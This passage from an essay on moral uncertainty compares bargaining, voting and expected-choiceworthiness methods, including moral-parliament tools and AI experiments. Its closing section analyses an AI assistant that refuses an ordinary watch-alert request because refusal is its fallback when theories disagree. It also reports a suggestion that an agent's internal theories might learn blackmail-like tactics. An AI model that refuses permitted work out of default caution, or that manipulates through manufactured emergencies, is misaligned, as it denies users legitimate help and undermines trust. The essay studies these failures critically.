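| 0.01 | 1% | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The 29% is low because this calculation counts credence twice, as it did when the theories owned shares of the budget. If the trustees took the most likely package instead of drawing lots, D's delegates would get nothing for their concession at a credence of 0.1, and would win only at a credence of about 0.14 or higher. If the fallback were doing nothing, there would be no trade, because granting no wishes and stimulating no wants is already the best package according to D, and its delegates would refuse everything else.

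Expected choiceworthiness can also favour the trade. If we take the scores at face value, granting wishes and leaving new wants alone has an expected score of 9, compared with 8 for doing both. But the trade has the lower expected score if *k* is below about 0.47.

### What other theories could trade

Delegates for a theory that condemns all desire alike may have nothing to trade. Suppose every satisfied desire is equally good on F and equally bad on the other theory. On both theories, an issue's importance then depends on how many desires it involves. If existing wishes matter 19 times as much as new wants on F, they also do on the other theory. Because the ratios are the same, the best the delegates can do by any bargain is 8 on F and −8 on the other theory.

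The result is different if existing wishes matter more on F for some other reason, such as how long people have had them, while the rival theory condemns both programmes equally. If each issue is worth 10 on the rival theory and F's scores are unchanged, bargaining from the lottery would give the rival theory's delegates a 38% chance of preventing new wants, compared with 29% for D's. They get more because they sacrifice more when they concede the wishes. But they benefit less from the trade, which raises their theory's score from −8 to −6.2, whereas it raised D's from −8 to −4.4.

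A milder theory can do worse than D. Antifrustrationism's delegates object only to new wants that might go unfulfilled. They don't object to the wish programme, so they can't offer to drop an objection to it in return for something else. If the fallback is the lottery, they keep their 10% chance of preventing new wants and get nothing more. D's delegates do better because D also condemns the wish programme, which F's delegates badly want.

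Delegates who don't care about desire lose nothing by trading away their votes on it. Suppose the trustees put 0.1 of their credence in a theory, K, on which only knowledge has value, leaving 0.8 for F and 0.1 for D. K's delegates want the trust to publish its records. F's and D's slightly prefer to keep them private, and publishing would be 1 point worse on F. In a parliament with a proportional lottery, if K's 10 votes would otherwise go to D's side, giving them to F's side could raise the chance of granting wishes from 80% to 90%, which adds 1.9 points on F. F's delegates could repay K's by casting all 80 of their votes for publication, which lowers the expected value on F by only 0.8 points.

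How many votes K's delegates can get in exchange for their support on wishes depends on how they would otherwise have voted. If they would have abstained, the chance of granting wishes would already be 80/90, and their support would add only about 0.2 on F, so F's delegates would offer at most 21 votes on publication. If K's delegates would have backed the wishes anyway, F's delegates would offer nothing. K gives no basis for choosing between these assumptions, because every way of voting on wishes is equally good on K. Its delegates could get many votes only by announcing that they would vote with D's side unless F's delegates agreed to the trade, and that is hard to distinguish from the blackmail Bostrom wanted to forbid.

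### The small-worlds problem

Jenny's two answers can't both be right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, adapting a term that the statistician Leonard Savage used in decision theory. A small world is a model of one decision that leaves out everything else the person will have to decide. In principle, the correct model would include every choice she will ever face, but nobody can use it. A practical method therefore needs to give about the same answers in small models as in large ones, and the Nash solution doesn't.

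Even without lotteries, deciding issues separately can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose the trustees divide their credence equally among three theories, and a different project does best on each theory. Each project scores 3 on that theory and −1 on each of the other two. If the delegates vote on the projects one at a time, each project loses two to one, and the trust scores 0 on every theory. Funding all three would have scored 1 on every theory.

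Trading votes would let the delegates pass all three projects, but the delegates of two theories could do better by passing only their own two. Each of those theories would then score 2, and the third would score −2. Ord notes that a trade between people can likewise make things worse according to the moral views of people outside it. In the trust, deals could exclude a small theory more often than they include it, unless the rules require every theory to gain, as the Nash solution does.

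Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that considers decisions narrowly can't tell when a theory's delegates should give way now to win something more important later. Settling everything in one vote would solve this problem, as it would solve the cycles, but with the same practical difficulties. They acknowledge that the risk of dominated sequences is one reason people lean towards maximising expected choiceworthiness.

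With a fixed common scale, expected choiceworthiness avoids the small-worlds problem, provided that the issues are independent according to every theory. If *k* is 1, leaving new wants alone has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on F and an expected gain of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 on D. The trustees can work this out without considering existing wishes. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the version that equalises the theories' spread has a small-worlds problem too. If the trustees equalise ranges on each issue separately, F decides both issues because it has nine times the credence. If they equalise ranges over the four packages, the trade comes out best. The objection therefore applies to more than bargaining, which weakens one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's reasons for preferring to equalise spread.

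Plant gives the more ordinary example of a student who has credence 0.4 in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) and 0.6 in one that prioritises relieving poverty. She is choosing a career, in AI safety or international development, and where to donate. On the first theory, time and money are each worth five times as much when spent on AI safety as on poverty, while on the second they are each worth twice as much when spent on poverty. If she makes the choices separately, she might split her career as well as her donations, and a split career would probably fail in both fields. If she makes them together, she could specialise in one field and give most of her donations to the other.

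The student's gain comes from not wasting a career by dividing it. This isn't quite the trade that Jenny made, because both of the student's theories give her career the same importance relative to her donations. Plant thinks such cases show only that planning a life is complicated, even for people with no moral doubts, and that we shouldn't respond with simplistic rules. That seems fair for the student, who can see both choices coming, but it doesn't help someone whose choices have no obvious boundary decide where to stop.

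### Plans an agent can decide on now

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options should be the plans she is able to decide on when she is choosing, since she consults a theory of moral uncertainty to decide what to do. They call this decisionism and take the idea from Brian Hedden. Almost anyone could decide on one of Jenny's four packages, so Jenny should consider them together, and the only permissible package is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction. Nobody could decide now on a plan for everything that might happen in the rest of her life, unless she knew she was about to die. Decisionism therefore rules out both the unmanageable model and the one that is too small.

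This is a good answer for the trustees if they consider both questions together. It helps less if the question about new wants comes up a year after the trust has settled the one about wishes. Decisionism is a view about which options to compare, and the trustees did nothing wrong by its standards, because they could not have chosen a package they hadn't thought of. But they may still end up with a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on both theories, than another they could have made.

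The reply from Kaczmarek and colleagues relies on the limits of human planning. An agent without those limits could decide on a plan for its entire future, so decisionism would require it to use something close to the complete model. It would find every available trade and avoid dominated sequences, which seems to be an advantage. But a small theory's influence would then depend on how far ahead the agent could see.

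Suppose the trustees decide on ten years of wish programmes at once, each with the same stakes as before, along with a single decision about new wants. New wants then account for only 1 of the 191 points at stake on F. With worst scores as the disagreement point, D's delegates win the issue outright once D's credence reaches about 0.005, instead of 0.05. With the credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point, and with exponents, they need about 0.07 instead of 0.2. Two trusts with the same credences and the same future could therefore treat new wants differently because one was better at planning ahead. A defender can say that what we ought to do often depends on what we can do, but it is strange that the ability to plan wishes gives D so much more power over advertising.

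An agent that plans far ahead could also make deals about events that may never happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will invent a way of creating cravings in millions of people at once. According to D, nearly everything depends on what the trust does if that happens. D's delegates might therefore give up all their influence if nobody invents it in return for control of the trust if somebody does. If the invention never comes, the deal will bind the trustees to ignore D, even though they still find it as probable as before.

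One repair is to honour only the contracts that the delegates would have made if they had known what the trustees know now. D would then keep its say, because its delegates would not have given up their influence for nothing. But the deal benefited both sides only while neither knew what would happen, so an agent that always rewrote its contracts in hindsight would lose such trades. Moral learning raises a similar difficulty. An agent that settled everything today would have to plan for changes in its credences and give each possible change a probability. Otherwise it would keep obeying the moral opinions it held when it made the plan.

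Decisionism therefore suits a person or a small trust better than it suits an agent that can plan without limit. Such an agent may be able to decide on a plan, but that seems a poor reason to commit to all of it, at least while the agent may still learn more about which theory is true.

### Trade between people

People with different moral views can trade much as delegates do. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty. She used to give about $100 a year to that cause and wouldn't have given more for its own sake. Each gives up something fairly minor and gets a result they think is much more important.

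People who are directly opposed on one issue can still trade if they are not directly opposed on another. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They realise that their donations would cancel each other out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, much as the two representatives in Procreation agreed to buy bed nets. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, and he would give his remaining $9,000 to gun control.

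Ord also describes a trade within one person. Alex would love to fly from Boston to Paris but thinks the carbon emissions would be wrong. A friend suggests that he fly and pay to offset twice the emissions. Alex would enjoy this more than staying at home, and it is also better by his moral standards. Like Jenny, he has two sets of standards and a package that does well on both.

The parallel with moral uncertainty is weaker when it comes to trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet. Ord suggests that strangers could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat, a safeguard that imaginary delegates don't need. But Victoria also needs to know that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and even Paul may not be sure of that. The same uncertainty arose over K's votes, though in K's case there is no fact to discover. Ord adds that trade can reward bad behaviour, since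 someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

Another difference is that people have a default. If Victoria and Paul don't agree, he will go on eating meat and she will go on giving about $100, so we can see whether a proposed deal benefits them both. Ord says that moral uncertainty has no such default, so a bargaining method has to supply one. At a credence of 0.1, D's delegates had a 29% chance of preventing new wants under one default and were certain to prevent them under another.

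People can also owe each other things. If Christopher has already sent his $1,000 to Oxfam and Rebecca then changes her mind about guns, she still owes him her part of the bargain. But trustees who became certain that D was false would owe D nothing, even if its delegates had conceded the wishes years earlier in return for a promise about advertising. Trades over time are therefore risky for a small theory, because its delegates may give something up now and lose their seats before the trustees keep their promise. They would be safer trading concessions that take effect at the same time.

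## Tests with people, planning tools and AI systems

The trustees have only a few theories and three programmes, so they can work out their bargains on paper. Donors with more theories or programmes to consider can use the Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities, software that lets them assign delegates to moral views and see how different rules would divide a budget.

### Software for donors

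A user describes a moral view by rating the importance of things such as fish, future people, pleasure and justice from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The user also describes each project by its scale, its risks and the share of its benefits that goes to each of these things. The tool then calculates how strongly each view supports each project.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It assigned two thirds of the delegates to forms of utilitarianism, based on a 2019 survey. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. My Favourite Theory favoured the catastrophe projects. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI, where the stakes are enormous on some views, and ranked-choice voting picked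 shrimp welfare. The moral marketplace and Nash bargaining spread the money most widely.

In 2025 the same team adapted the tool to other questions, including how to divide money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. The team estimated that $1 million could help about 50 million chickens or 1.5 billion shrimp. Every view in this parliament had the same number of delegates. On some views, a shrimp's welfare counts for a little under half as much as a chicken's, so shrimp score about 13 times as high as chickens. On others, which compare animals by features of the nervous system such as the number of neurons, chickens score about 1.4 times as high as shrimp. Both ratios leave out adjustments for risk and for the chance that the animals aren't sentient.

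| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Moral marketplace | all four kinds of animal |
| Nash bargaining | chickens, shrimp and insects, with the money for fish moved to the other three |
| Approval voting | much the same as Nash bargaining |
| Maximin | chickens only |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | shrimp only |

The choice of rule matters even more to a small party than to these equal ones. Maximin ignores credence, so chickens would presumably still get everything even if only one delegate in a hundred held a neuron-based view. That delegate would control 1% of the money in the marketplace and none under My Favourite Theory.

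In the model of effective altruists, the marketplace and Nash bargaining gave very similar results, probably because the views seldom opposed each other. If the lowest importance a view can give something is 0, its delegates may not care about a project but will rarely want to stop it, so they have little to trade. Tranquilism likewise kept exactly its tenth of the trust's budget, while D moved more than a fifth of it because it opposed F directly. With a scale that starts at 0, a user could enter a theory on which satisfying desire is worthless, but not one on which it is bad.

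The figures assumed for the projects can affect the result as much as the choice of rule. One hypothetical project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. It did poorly under most rules at its default scale. When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favoured it, though approval voting still didn't. Bargaining protects against a theory that multiplies all its scores, but not against a mistaken estimate of how much good one project does. The team also chose the default scales partly so that each view would rank the projects in an intuitive order. The tool is therefore better for comparing rules than for deciding which charities to fund.

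### Which compromises people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the highest sum or to the highest Nash product. They asked American adults to imagine a local health department considering three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201.

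The main test used 18 scenarios in which the Nash product and the sum favoured different proposals. Each came in four versions, about costs, waiting times, travel times or years of life. Of 216 answers from people who saw only the numbers, 116 matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. Other participants also saw charts that showed each proposal as an area, representing the sum, or as a box whose volume was the product. In each of these groups, between 145 and 165 of 216 answers matched the Nash product, even in the group whose only chart showed the sum.

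Answers given without charts are less reliable. In scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers picked it, and guessing would have produced 44. With charts, between 85 and 100 did. Participants also preferred the Nash product to two other rules that favour equality, one that helps the worst-off group as much as possible and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum.

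This is good evidence about compromises between equal groups who all stand to gain, but much weaker evidence about D, which has a tenth of the credence and loses whenever F gains. An experiment closer to the trust would have groups of 90 and 10 people, and proposals that helped one group at the other's expense. The participants may also have wanted to be fair to the groups. Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas apply when one person is torn between values, but that the same assumptions may not.

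They also found that the two rules disagree in both real data sets and invented scenarios, though how often varies widely with the data. The rules gave different answers in about 17% of randomly generated scenarios, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases (about 0.7%) from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom self-driving cars should save.

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios where the rules agreed, it picked the recommended proposal more often than chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Smaller models performed closer to chance. All these models are now several generations old, so we can learn little about current ones from the results.

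Recognising a good compromise is also easier than negotiating one. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), human negotiators give too much weight to first offers, fear losses and accept early deals, so they often miss agreements that would be better for both sides. An AI that learned to bargain by imitating them might make the same mistakes when bargaining for F and D.

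### Theories that vote inside an agent

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the scores they receive. Here, each action received a score under each of two theories, a utilitarian one that counted all harm and a deontological one that counted only harm the agent caused.

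The first of their two voting methods, Nash voting, is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. It is different from the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory gets the same budget of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the program multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest weighted vote total.

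In the simplest world, a trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. When each run contained one such decision, both theories cast all their votes on it, and the theory with the higher credence won whether two people were in danger or many. When each run contained two decisions, and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, the theories learned to save votes when little was at stake so they could use them when the stakes were higher. Delegates can shift their influence between issues in a similar way by trading, but that requires an agreement.

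A small theory could gain from saving its votes. Suppose F and D each have ten votes to spend on ten wishes, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. If F spends one vote on each wish, its weighted vote on each is 0.9. D can save all ten votes for the wish it most wants to prevent and win there with a weighted vote of 1. But if F could predict which wish that was, it could stop D by spending slightly more than 1.1 votes on it.

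The same ability to predict an opponent prevented compromise in another of the grid worlds.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |

Diverting the trolley looks like a sensible compromise when *X* is large and the credences are similar. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose it, because the votes of the theory with even slightly more credence could always secure that theory's preferred option. The agent occasionally chose the compromise when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they would face.

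The second method, variance voting, equalises the theories' variance before weighting them by credence. It found the compromise and responded to the number of people in danger. But it failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but including it increased the variance of the utilitarian scores so much that the utilitarian theory lost influence over the other choices. The agent then often did nothing where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. The absurd rat study caused the same problem for Abdullah's grants. Removing the doomsday action would be easy here, but identifying every such option in a complicated world would be hard. Nash voting did not have this problem.

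Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either method for every case. They also suggest, without having tested it, that under Nash voting a theory might learn to create emergencies for its rivals to make them use up their votes. This would be a form of the blackmail Bostrom wanted to forbid, learned without anyone programming it.

The credences in these experiments came from outside the agent. A designer could choose them or base them on a survey of the people affected. The agents can train on a wide range of credences, so the designer can change the numbers later without retraining the agents. This matters for a small theory because new evidence for it might otherwise come too late to affect what the agent does.

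### Ranks instead of credences

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. Its program assesses a plan in hindsight from each of the plan's possible outcomes. It counts an objection if another plan would have led to a better outcome on some theory and was foreseeably the better choice. It ignores objections from a lower-ranked theory when a higher-ranked one favours the plan. It then picks the plan with the fewest objections, weighting each by the probability of its outcome.

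In one test of the planning program, a man called Hal has lost his insulin and will probably die before the next delivery, due in 200 minutes. He can take some from his neighbour Carla, who runs a smaller risk of dying without it. When Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal rank, the program's plan was for Hal to steal the insulin, with a weighted objection score of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the plan was for Hal to wait at home, because no risk to her was acceptable.

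A ranking can't represent a credence of 0.1. If D ranked below F, it would matter only when F was indifferent. If they ranked equally, D's objections would count as much as F's. If D ranked above F, it would have a veto. The program may suit someone who knows which theories take priority, but it gives the trustees no way to use their judgement that F is nine times as likely as D.

### Credences that change with the context

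In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil keep credences but let them vary with the situation and with each action. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin in a country under blockade. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 0.4 in a deontological theory, which favours saving the patient. But the robot can't predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin is unreliable. One of their methods multiplies the utilitarian credence for that action by 0.1 and then rescales both credences to sum to 1, which gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the deontological theory.

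With their scores, the robot saves the patient, as it would have done without the adjustment. In a second example, the adjustment changes the result. Two versions of utilitarianism both score the insulin higher, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. The different weights on the two actions produce totals of 2.2 for the insulin and about 2.6 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories rank the insulin first.

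Szabo and Modgil defend this by comparison with Simpson's paradox. At one university, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains how the numbers can come out this way, but not why a robot should do what every theory it takes seriously advises against.

The method could also give a small theory most of the weight. Suppose a program deciding about wishes is bad at predicting what will fulfil people, and therefore multiplies F's credence for granting a wish by 0.1. F's 0.9 becomes 0.09, and D's 0.1 stays the same. After rescaling, D has 53% of the weight on that action because it is easier to apply, even though no one has found new evidence for it. Szabo and Modgil's work is formal, and they have not tested which adjustments lead to good decisions.

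### Automated moral parliaments

Some researchers have proposed building a moral parliament into an AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that parts of a system could submit their decisions to an internal parliament, which might restrain a dangerous agent faster than a person could. Members that were unsure could ask people for help. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also favour a parliamentary approach and suggest ways to test it.

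*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an example in which 40% of the delegates represent utilitarianism, 30% Kantianism and 30% virtue ethics. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with beings that could be happier. The Kantians would oppose killing anyone but wouldn't insist on making people happy. The two parties could agree to keep humans alive and make their lives as good as possible.

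This deal works because the parties care about different things and each has enough seats to be worth bargaining with. Either condition may fail for a theory like D. Hendrycks writes that a moral parliament "does not guarantee that AIs would be beneficial for us", but he thinks it would probably make catastrophe less likely. He wants to combine it with other safeguards because each has flaws.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a moral parliament made of language models. Delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics each write an answer to a moral question, then take turns revising one another's answers. Each delegate scores the results from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. During training, a delegate gets little credit for a winning answer that scores poorly under its own theory, which discourages it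 from aiming only for high scores from the others.

The delegates revise answers together, but a weighted average of their scores then decides which answer wins. At the trust's credences, an answer that F's delegate scores 1 and D's scores 0 gets a total of 0.9. A compromise that F's delegate scores 0.9 would need more than 0.9 from D's delegate to beat it. A small theory's delegate might improve the answers during revision, but it has little power over which one wins.

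Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave three chatbots 40 examples of answers with human-chosen scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The squared errors were 35% to 72% lower than when the chatbots gave one overall score without the examples. But the comparison was uneven, because a single score can't match three different ones and the chatbots had no examples to learn from when they gave it. The test therefore shows that chatbots can learn to imitate these ratings, but it didn't measure whether a parliament of them would make better decisions. Ouwerx and colleagues themselves list cyclical preferences as a reason for pessimism.

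Methods that look for agreement could put a small theory at a disadvantage. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to pool several language models' moral judgements and adjust a model that departs from the consensus. The adjustment may correct mistakes, but it could also move a model away from an unpopular view that happens to be right.

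### An assistant that is unsure about desire

None of these experiments included a theory that condemns satisfying desire. In a possible test, a user asks an AI assistant to alert her as soon as any watch by her favourite maker goes on sale. The assistant has credence 0.9 in F and 0.1 in D, figures its developer chose or took from a survey. It can set up the alerts, send a daily summary, or refuse. The scores are invented.

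| Option | On F | On D |
|---|---|---|
| Instant alerts | 10 | −10 |
| Daily summary | 9.5 | −4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The assistant also needs a disagreement point, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes as a fallback that designers must specify but usually leave implicit. A developer who tells an assistant to refuse when in doubt may be thinking only of dangerous requests, such as help with making a weapon. But if the assistant also follows that instruction when its moral theories disagree, refusal becomes the disagreement point. D's delegate then already has its best available result, so it will reject both the alerts and the summary.

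The next table shows what the assistant would do under this fallback, under a Nash bargain that starts from each theory's worst score, and under expected choiceworthiness with the scores taken at face value.

| Credence in D | Fallback: refuse | Fallback: each theory's worst score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | refuse | daily summary | daily summary |
| 0.01 | refuse | 80% chance of alerts, 20% chance of summary | alerts |
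| One in a million | refuse | almost certainly alerts | alerts |

The veto would do more damage here than in the trust, where pain relief was good on both theories. Almost everything people ask an assistant for is something they want. If D condemned satisfying any desire, an assistant that refused by default would have to turn down every request unless fulfilling it also did something D counted as good. Under a milder theory that condemned only craving, the assistant could still fulfill most requests, so the developer would need to specify which account of desire the assistant finds plausible.

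Replacing the procedure with a negotiation among the people affected wouldn't solve this. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list everyone involved in a situation, imagine them negotiating for mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. The user and the watch seller would both take part, and both would want the alerts. D would have no representative, because it is a view about what is good for the user, not a person with something to lose.

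The assistant could also talk to the user before it decides. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that an assistant should not hide disagreements about values by echoing the user's opinion, and should change its position for good reasons rather than to please the user. Szabo and Modgil imagine such a conversation about a holiday, in which an assistant reminds a user called Sally that she usually looks for good-value hotels, and she replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in her room.

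The watch collector might also say that she enjoys the search, or that she has been trying to stop. Her answer would help the assistant judge whether the alerts would strengthen a craving she wants to lose, which matters under both F and D. It wouldn't show whether D is true, since a person can be happy with a desire that D condemns. If she ignored the question, the assistant would still need a fallback.
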